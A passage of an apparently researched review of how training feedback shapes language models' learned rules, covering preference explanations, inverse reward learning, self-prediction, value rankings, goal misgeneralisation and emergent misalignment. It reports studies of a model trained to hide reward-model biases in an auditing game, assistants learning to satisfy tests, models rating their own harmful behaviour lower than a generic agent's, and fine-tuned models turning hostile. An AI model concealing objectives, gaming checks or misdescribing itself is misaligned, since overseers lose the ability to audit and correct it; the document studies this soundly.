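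### What the principles miss

The principles that apply most widely tend to be the least accurate. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists applied to only 12 per cent of the choices but predicted 73 per cent of those correctly. A preference for overly long answers applied to 80 per cent of the choices and predicted 52 per cent of those correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how well a few features can explain people's choices between two answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then broke each difference down into 32 possible features, of which about four were active for any one pair. A language model described each feature in English, and a regression estimated how the feature affected people's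 choices.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. AUC measures how well a predictor ranks cases, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. About four active features per pair therefore gave roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. However, the predictions used the features' numerical values, not their English descriptions, which Movva and colleagues call incomplete. The experiment is better evidence that people's preferences depend on a few things than that those things can be stated in words.

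It also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because the numerical representations probably don't capture correctness. For the coding assistant, a list of such features would miss whether the program works, which is the most important part of the feedback.

The preferences in the datasets also conflicted. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), answers that refused a request had a win rate 31 percentage points lower, after controlling for length. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators preferred refusals when a request was violent or illegal. Developers often mix such datasets, and a short statement of the mixture would have to specify whose preferences apply in which cases. A dataset also has no information about preferences on anything that never differs between the two answers. If both answers always reflect secular values, people's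 choices don't show how they compare secular values with traditional ones. The model will still respond in some way when the subject comes up, but no principle extracted from the choices could predict how.

Even so, some of the descriptions capture things that affect training. Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which people had voted for harmful answers over refusals, and reported a 37 per cent gain in safety on RewardBench 2, a standard test, with no loss of general performance.

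Other methods begin with reasons that people or models can state. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to choose each of two options and condensed the reasons into 10 to 15 named dimensions. The dimensions covered 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but 6 per cent for answers from language models. These percentages don't measure how well the dimensions predict choices, since most of the variation may not matter to anyone. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, a preference model that relied on the named dimensions predicted new choices better than one that relied on random directions. Letting participants correct the model's inferences improved the predictions further.

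*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that a reward model made of 20 specialised parts can be fairly easy to interpret and still accurate. The descriptions of these parts mostly identify the kind of prompt each one handles, such as requests for personal advice, rather than what it rewards.

None of these methods shows why people chose as they did. Some AlpacaEval constitutions included a preference for redundant answers, which Findeis and colleagues doubt that anyone followed consciously. Not knowing the cause matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because training can reinforce a feature that merely accompanies people's choices. Findeis and colleagues also note that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, which is a bigger problem for prediction because those constitutions may disagree on other data.

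### Recovering a reward from a trained model

An accurate description of the feedback may not accurately describe the model. Rafailov and colleagues' formula turns a trained model's probabilities into implied rewards, but it gives a separate number for every reply instead of a rule. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to look for a simpler reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour.

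Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic text, using a known reward model. They then paired the trained models' harmless outputs with toxic outputs from before the training, and fitted a simple scoring layer to rank the harmless ones higher. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from harmless text with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the original reward model. Training the smaller model again with the recovered reward reduced its probability of producing toxic text from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original reward.

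However, the method relied on the researchers sorting the examples by toxicity, so the scoring layer could have learned to detect toxicity from the sorting alone, whatever the model had learned. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance, which is evidence against this explanation. But the method could only find a property that someone had already thought of. It would not have found the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins unless someone had sorted the answers by whether they mentioned goblins.

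The recovered reward wasn't unique either. Versions of the scoring layer from eight points in one run classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because it offers a choice of plausible interpretations, but it also makes it very hard to tell which reward the model learned.

A recovered reward of this kind is a list of weights rather than a sentence. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) obtained readable rewards by having a language model write them as code and keeping the versions that best explained an expert's behaviour. This worked for simulated robots, simple grid worlds and tasks on Android phones. The experts were agents performing well-defined tasks, whereas a chat assistant's behaviour has no obvious list of variables for the code to refer to.

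*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* examines what a model has learned from feedback without having to state it as a rule. It trains simple predictors to estimate, from the model's internal activity, what feedback an output would have received, and compares the estimates with the true feedback. A close match would show that the model had learned to tell apart outputs that received different feedback, even if nobody could describe the difference in words.

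### Fifty-two biases with one theme

In a 2025 auditing game, researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model's trainers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Another was that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide its biases.

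Such a model can be described either by a list of 52 habits or by a general rule, "do what reward models are thought to like", together with the model's beliefs about what they like. Only the second description predicts what the model would do if it acquired a 53rd belief.

*Diff Mining* compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. In this model, it picked out "Kotlin", "chocolate" and other tokens connected with individual biases, along with several tokens for "AI", which reflect the theme the biases share. Training had therefore left readable traces of both the details and the theme, despite the attempt to hide them. However, the trainers had put the theme there deliberately and had started from written statements. Recovering a statement that someone has taught a model is much easier than finding one for dispositions that developed from millions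 of unexplained grades.

### Asking the model

A simpler method is to ask the model what it would do. *Looking Inward* (2024) gives some reason to expect this to work. Models trained to predict features of their own answers predicted them better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions adapted when researchers changed the models' behaviour. But it is easier for a model to predict its answer to one prompt than to describe a tendency across many situations.

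Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can do the latter. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, and asked the models to predict these rates. For example, they measured how often Llama 3.3 70B gave up a correct answer in each of many academic subjects when the user objected. The model predicted it would never do so in any subject. The table gives average correlations across nine evaluations and 12 models or model versions.

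| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its statement about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
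| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself therefore seems to mostly describe AI assistants in general, with a bias in its own favour. Given only a description of the situation, models estimate rates of harmful behaviour that are 0.15 lower on average for themselves than for a generic agent.

Similarity between the models may explain why their statements predicted little in the test of academic ability, where about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. It does not explain the result in tests of whether agents follow company policies, where the share was about 97 per cent and the statements still predicted little. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of behaviour across many situations exists only in the model's policy as a whole, and that no single run of the network represents it, so the model cannot draw on it when asked. They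 also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models' statements partly described how they had behaved before the training.

These results are evidence against relying on self-description to find a short statement of what a model has learned. Such a statement may still exist, since a person can have a very regular habit without knowing it. The last row of the table suggests that a good description of assistants in general would predict a fair amount about any one of them.

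### Rankings that hold only in context

A ranking of values is another kind of short statement. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, builds one for each model by asking it to choose one option from each of thousands of pairs, with every pair shown in both orders. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted similar rankings for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had left out when fitting them, so one list summarises a model's answers to such questions very well.

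MINT Research found much less order with a stricter test, which compared a series of increasingly good outcomes with one fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life. A consistent model should choose the outcome more often as the outcome gets better, but on average the models' rankings followed this pattern only 59.5 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible, because a model that gets each of six steps in the right order 92 per cent of the time gets all six right only about 61 per cent of the time. Chance may also explain some of the disorder, since the alligator comparison used only 20 trials at each level.

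A more serious difficulty is that values can change with the context. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) mapped the values that appear in real conversations with a language model and found that many are specific to particular contexts. The language of the question also matters. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 dilemmas about values, then repeated them in English translation. The probabilities of the models' choices changed by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six answers per model reversed. The differences between models stayed much the same, but a ranking measured in one language would have wrongly predicted several answers in the other.

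Rankings also predict actions less well than they predict answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, using only their answers to direct questions. It then used these estimates to predict the models' choices in the last round of economic games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong for the model's own payoff.

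In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026), most models' rankings agreed with the results of Petri, a tool for automated audits of behaviour, on a small number of comparisons. But rewriting requests that a model sometimes refused, so that they expressed values the model ranked highly, generally didn't change whether it refused. Hua and colleagues describe the work as an interim note, so neither result deserves much weight. As the title of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggests, a model may reliably say that it prefers an outcome without working any harder to bring it about.

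A short statement can describe behaviour that depends on context if the behaviour varies in a simple pattern, as in "frank with experts and gentle with beginners". If every language, topic and kind of task needs its own clause, the statement becomes a list of habits.

### Different motives behind the same behaviour

A statement can predict behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what produces it. This is an identification problem, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour on nearly every ordinary input, and observing ordinary behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. The eight recovered rewards for avoiding toxic text and the coding assistant's four rules are small examples.

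More testing of the same kind helps little. If two rules lead to different behaviour on one prompt in 10,000, the probability that 5,000 randomly chosen prompts include none on which they differ is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. A researcher can instead write a prompt on which the rules differ, for example by giving the assistant a test that contradicts the request. This works only if the researcher has thought of both rules and the model doesn't treat the prompt as an obvious evaluation.

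The identification problem matters most when the rare cases are the important ones, such as work that the assistant expects nobody to review.

### Inverse constitution learning

Some alignment researchers have proposed a more ambitious version of these methods, called inverse constitution learning. Developers often write a constitution and train a model to follow it, but a model could perform equally well in that training with any of several sets of motives. Inverse constitution learning would use the trained model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the constitution it actually follows.

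Findeis and colleagues' constitutions are flat lists of principles. Inverse constitution learning is meant to produce a hierarchy that shows which of a model's priorities gives way when two conflict. Its proponents would consider even one level of this hierarchy valuable. For example, researchers might find that avoiding harm normally overrides helping in a model, and predict the point at which it does. They could easily test this prediction by writing requests on either side of that point. They would also change the model's situation and look for different internal processes behind similar answers, to separate motives that ordinary behaviour can't distinguish.

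The proponents themselves doubt that English can fully state what they hope to find. They compare the task to describing an author's style, where a critic can list favourite words and typical sentences but would struggle to explain briefly how these interact. One model's flattery might similarly depend on a complicated relation between seeking approval, following instructions and being uncertain. The proponents expect to need a structure built from features that a program has learned, with English used only to label its parts.

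A short statement can capture a complex style if the reader already knows what it refers to. "Write like Hemingway" works for anyone who knows his books, and "act as a conscientious engineer would" might work in the same way for a model that already has the concept. A short statement is less likely to capture a disposition that pretraining text never described, because no existing phrase refers to it.

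A description can also be short but impossible to put into words. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained take up less space than a typical sentence, but nobody can read them as an instruction. If the parameters mainly changed the model's style, as Morris and colleagues suspect, a prompt asking for that style should produce much of the same improvement.

### A test of the claim

An experiment based on the same idea could largely settle the question. Researchers would train a model on feedback they have in full, then write descriptions of the result, ranging from one sentence to many pages. They would give each description as an instruction to a copy of the model from before the training, and measure how closely the copy's behaviour matched the trained model's. The upper limit would be how closely the trained model matched itself on repeated attempts. The researchers would also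 test a description of capable AI assistants in general, as a baseline, which Blandfort and Pawar's results show is necessary.

Many of the prompts would have to be ones for which the competing descriptions predict different behaviour, such as faulty tests, tasks that nobody will grade and requests unrelated to the training. If a page of text brought the copy close to the upper limit on these prompts too, the summary view would be right about this model, and English would be enough to state the summary. If the match improved only gradually as the text got longer, and each new sentence corrected only the cases it mentioned, the model would look more like a collection of habits. A description that worked on ordinary prompts but failed on these would only summarise the feedback.

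If every description failed, the result would be harder to interpret. The copy might be bad at following instructions, as GPT-3.5-Turbo was with the reversed principles, so researchers would need to test the descriptions on several models. They could also try a very small numerical update to the copy's parameters. If an update of a few bytes reproduced the behaviour and no text did, the learned rule would be short but not expressible in English.

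A last step would test whether the description identifies what training acted on. Researchers would change one clause of the description, relabel the feedback to match, and retrain the model from the start. Movva and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a single feature when they relabelled votes against refusals. A correct description should also predict how the retrained model behaves on prompts far from the relabelled examples.

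## Which of the rules that fit the feedback a model learns

An accurate description of a trained model doesn't explain why training produced that behaviour rather than another that would have scored as well. In the coin game mentioned earlier, the agent learned to run right, but three other rules would also have earned full reward: go to the coin, go to either the coin or the right-hand end, or go only to a coin at the right-hand end.

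### Correct rewards and unintended goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In one, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

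An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that the trained agent missed the real coin somewhat less often. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. It suggests the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

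Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, because in those levels running right earns less reward than going to the coin. A few contradictory examples aren't always enough. In a maze game, agents trained to reach a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

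The same rewards can teach two parts of one system different rules. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

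*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes cases outside this family of games. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that one too, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have detected that it was losing points. This is fairly direct evidence that the agent was not pursuing reward.

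In another case, an agent collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the time after the monsters were gone and did not make this mistake. The agent's own success can also create the new situation. An agent rewarded for chopping trees became so good at it that it cut down nearly all of them. It learned to leave enough for the forest to regrow only after a long period of almost no reward.

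The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for two unknown values before doing a sum. When they asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. InstructGPT may be another case. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have learned to be informative from training only on harmless questions. But the people comparing its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice.

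In all of these cases except possibly the last, the feedback was correct but did not fully specify the goal. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples show that correct feedback can produce an unintended goal, but not how often it does.

### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that use simpler features, or that come up more often, than the reward itself. In another of their mazes, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. One might conclude that colour is a simpler feature than shape for the agent's neural network.

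Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that the original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. When they removed this difference, most agents still preferred the gem.

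Part of the explanation is how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either grid or both. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green grid, so an agent that uses only that grid will go to the yellow gem. If the line is green instead, an agent that uses only the red grid will go to the gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made agents choose between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly.

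These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting parameters and the mazes they trained on. The preference for green over red lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of grid is only part of the explanation. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was highly capable. Two training runs with the same rewards can therefore produce different rules by chance, and an explanation of one model's behaviour may not apply to another.

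### Training on one goal and then another

Language models are trained in several stages, so a rule learned in one stage may affect what the model learns in the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes. Each maze contained a black, red or blue goal object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it added 1 point to the score, and every other step subtracted 0.1.

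Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an extra object that didn't affect the reward. They then tested all 298 agents 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals.

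No agent had trained on choosing between two rewarded objects, so its choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will reach first. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences that training had never directly required. This doesn't mean that they represented a goal, because a network that simply moves towards whatever looks most like its training target would also rank objects consistently.

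Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, which is the opposite of the result with the yellow line and gem. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The two experiments used different networks and images, but their results together show that neither colour nor shape is simpler for neural networks in general.

After the second stage, agents still valued the first goal's colour and shape, even if the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened that feature and the agent learned much less about the second goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

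### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small mathematical model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces each agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape in the tests, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

The model first assigns a value to each object by adding a value for its colour and a value for its shape. If two objects have values a and b, the probability that the agent reaches the first one is

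eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1)

The 1 stands for the possibility that the agent reaches neither before time runs out. The model then simulates training on a goal by changing the hidden numbers in the direction that makes reaching the goal more likely. A term with weight τ rewards some randomness, which stops the goal's value from rising forever. Without a distractor, the value settles at 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

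Training on one goal also changes the value of other objects. If training on goal g continues until it settles, the new value of any object or feature o is

new v(o) = old v(o) + (1/τ − old v(g)) × k(o, g) / k(g, g)

The expression in the first brackets is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The function k measures how similar two things are as far as the network is concerned, and k(g, g) is larger for features that the network learns quickly. Brown and Young estimated these similarities from the agents' choices. They found 8.9 for a cross with itself, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond, along with smaller numbers for pairs of different features, and τ came to 0.698. The table applies the formula to these estimates, starting every value at zero for simplicity. (The fitted model starts slightly below zero and runs for a fixed number of steps.)

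| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An agent trained only on red crosses learns mostly about crosses, while one trained only on red diamonds learns more about red. In the third row, red is already valuable when the second stage begins, so the red cross starts with a value of 0.60 and needs to rise by only 0.83 instead of 1.43. That leaves less for the agent to learn about crosses, and training on crosses hardly lowers the value of diamonds. By this calculation, the agent would slightly prefer a diamond to a cross of the same colour, even though it trained on crosses last. Reversing the stages more than doubles the value of the cross. Psychologists call a similar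 effect in animals "blocking". An animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the food.

The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the average KL divergence between its predictions and the agents' choices, and compared the model with simpler versions. The last column shows the results for two-stage agents when each version was fitted only to one-stage agents.

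| Version | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores similarity between different features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Any model that adds separate values for colour and shape must have an error of at least 0.125 on all agents. The full model therefore achieves about 89 per cent of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. It correctly predicts the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent if one ignores the chance of reaching neither object.

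The comparison gives strong evidence that earlier stages matter, because the version with only the last stage does much worse. The evidence that their order matters is weaker, because a version that treats both stages as simultaneous does almost as well on the full data, as Brown and Young acknowledge. The average somewhat understates the effect of order, because order can't matter for agents with one stage, and the researchers saw strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature. The difference is larger in the test on two-stage agents.

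It is unclear how far the results apply to language models. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and at most two stages, and their networks began with random parameters. A language model's preferences may also not divide neatly into parts. The value of honesty in a medical answer, for example, may not be the sum of a value for honesty and a value for medicine. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found differences between seeds, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than the results for any one agent.

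### Two reward models with the same training data

Some rules are easier for networks to learn than others, and this also affects language models. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of learning people's preferences. An explicit reward model converts the network's internal representation of a whole answer into a score. An implicit reward model computes its score from the change in the answer's probability, using the formula from Rafailov and colleagues. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same measure of error.

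Razin and colleagues prove that the explicit and implicit models can nevertheless learn different rules. Their theorem assumes that every answer is one token long, that the internal representations don't change during training, and that both models can rank all the training answers correctly. The explicit model learns one set of weights for all answers. If "yes" and "sure" have similar representations, training it to prefer "yes" to "no" will also raise its score for "sure". The implicit model has separate weights for each token. When it compares two tokens, only those tokens' weights affect the difference in score, so training on "yes" and "no" doesn't change how it compares "sure" with "never".

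With small enough training steps, both models eventually rank the training answers perfectly. On pairs of tokens that weren't in the training data, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50 per cent, the same as guessing, however long it trains. The explicit model can do much better if the representations already separate good answers from bad ones in a way that carries over to the new tokens.

The experiments used longer answers and trained all the parameters. In one, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed. Both models ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit model still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit model was right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. This is probably because different ways of agreeing are alternatives for the same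 place in a reply, so making one wording more probable can make the others less so.

The difference was smaller with realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons between chat answers, the explicit models were right 75 per cent of the time on new examples and the implicit models 65 per cent. On paraphrased or translated answers, the figures were 67 and 60 per cent. But on mathematics and code, which were further from the training data, the implicit models did better, with 72 per cent against 62 per cent for the explicit models. Relying on wording therefore does not always make a model less accurate, and Razin and colleagues leave open why it helped here.

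An implicit model can evidently learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which counts against the idea that it does worse than an explicit model because it has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes in new puzzles 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, although it couldn't produce a single valid route.

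The two kinds of model had the same evidence, so what a network learns can't depend only on which rule is the shortest that fits the evidence. It also depends on how the network turns its parameters into a score. This matters for chat assistants because Rafailov and colleagues' training method produces a policy that is itself the implicit reward model. A developer who trains an assistant this way on examples of polite refusals may teach it particular phrases more than the general idea of refusing.

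### What makes a rule simple

One general reason to expect networks to favour simple rules is that many different parameter settings produce the same simple behaviour. Suppose a single artificial neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible rules for mapping the inputs to an output, and two of them always give the same answer. If all 16 were equally likely, these two would come up 12.5 per cent of the time. But if w₁, w₂ and b are picked uniformly at random between −1 and 1, they come up 54 per cent of the time. The more complicated rule "output 1 when exactly one input is 1" never comes up.

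Larger networks have a similar bias. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts an experiment in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave deep networks random parameters and found that the networks favoured simple functions before any training. They argue that this is why networks generalise well, since patterns in real data also tend to be simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds the condition that the data must be simple in much the same sense as the functions the network favours. For data with little structure, the same bias would probably make generalisation worse.

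A bias of this kind may still not favour the intended rule over the proxy. Suppose a random neuron has two inputs, one for whether the agent is at the coin and one for whether it is at the right-hand end. The neurons that fit the training levels output 1 when both inputs are true and 0 when neither is. Of these, two-sevenths depend only on the coin, two-sevenths depend only on the end, two-sevenths output 1 when either input is true, and one-seventh output 1 only when both are. The intended rule (reach the coin) and the proxy (reach the end) are therefore equally common, and they take about equally long to state.

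The tie breaks if the network receives one signal more strongly. Suppose the right-hand end produces an input of 2 and the coin an input of 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient training changes each in proportion to its input, so the end's weight, w₂, grows twice as fast as the coin's weight, w₁. Because w₂ multiplies an input twice as large, the end contributes four times as much to the total as the coin. "Simplest" here means most salient to the network. Cross shapes in the mazes and particular wordings in the implicit reward models seem to have had a similar advantage.

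For a network that has already learned something, the easiest rule may be the one nearest to its present behaviour. This is true in Brown and Young's formula, where each stage of training makes the smallest change to the hidden numbers that gives the new goal its full value. A feature is salient if a small change raises its value a lot, so salience and nearness are closely related. Both are also related to length if a rule's length is the size of the update it requires. By that measure, a rule can become shorter as training proceeds.

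If the coding assistant already works like a careful engineer and passes nearly every test, it has little more to gain from learning "make the tests pass" as a separate rule. If it instead learned to satisfy tests first, later training in careful engineering might add less than its developers expected. Nobody has tested this prediction on a language model, and the maze results only make it plausible.

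The summary view correctly predicts that learned rules will tend to be simple, but by itself it doesn't predict which of several simple rules a network will learn. It also has trouble explaining why the order of training matters, because Bayes's rule gives the same answer whichever piece of evidence comes first, and so does the KL-penalised optimum if each stage starts from the result of the last. The character view has the same trouble if one takes its Bayesian form literally. One would expect order to matter if reinforcement builds habits one after another, with each success leaving less for later habits to gain. In Brown and Young's mazes, though, what the agents learned depended much more on which goals they had trained on than on the order.

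## How far narrow feedback spreads

The agents in the mazes and games learned an unintended rule for the task they trained on. Training a language model on one task can also change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. In several experiments, researchers trained a model on one narrow behaviour and then measured how much of its other behaviour had changed.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

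Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026. Their models already had safety training, but after fine-tuning on insecure code they sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers, even to messages such as "I am bored". Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

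Control datasets help identify the cause. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, report that very similar examples without the misbehaviour don't have this effect, so training on code isn't enough to cause it. Training on insecure code also does less damage when the user in the examples requests it for an educational reason. What spreads therefore depends on both the assistant's answer and the context in which it is given.

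Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports can make a model broadly misaligned. The training data needn't be harmful. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned to some extent when trained on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not when trained on popular ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used human-written chemistry answers from Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused it to a lesser degree. Some of the change may therefore come from a model losing its earlier safety training, which any further fine-tuning can weaken.

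Emergent misalignment is one case of a wider pattern that Betley and colleagues call weird generalisation, in which training on a narrow behaviour leads to a much broader one. In another case, a model learned archaic bird names and then answered as if it were the nineteenth century. Old bird names are harmless, so an explanation that concerns only harm can't cover both results.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues trained Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, and 4.5 per cent of its answers were coherent and misaligned. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha,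 Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on the insecure code, and its average misalignment score across several tests rose by about 4 percentage points. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and notes that even a rank-1 update can produce it. Differences in data and in what counts as consistent may explain part of the disagreement. Measured rates also change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. In a check by Li and colleagues, an AI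 judge's scores correlated with a person's at only about 0.6.

Small features of the data, such as answer length, also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

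### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, or it could learn to behave badly more generally. Soligo and colleagues compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the same work found consistently lower training loss for the general solution, which means it fits the examples better.

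A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where the score s starts at −6, which gives 0.25 per cent. Two features can raise the score, one present in every conversation and the other only in medical ones. Training on bad medical advice raises the score on medical questions by 8, to 2, which raises the probability to 88 per cent.

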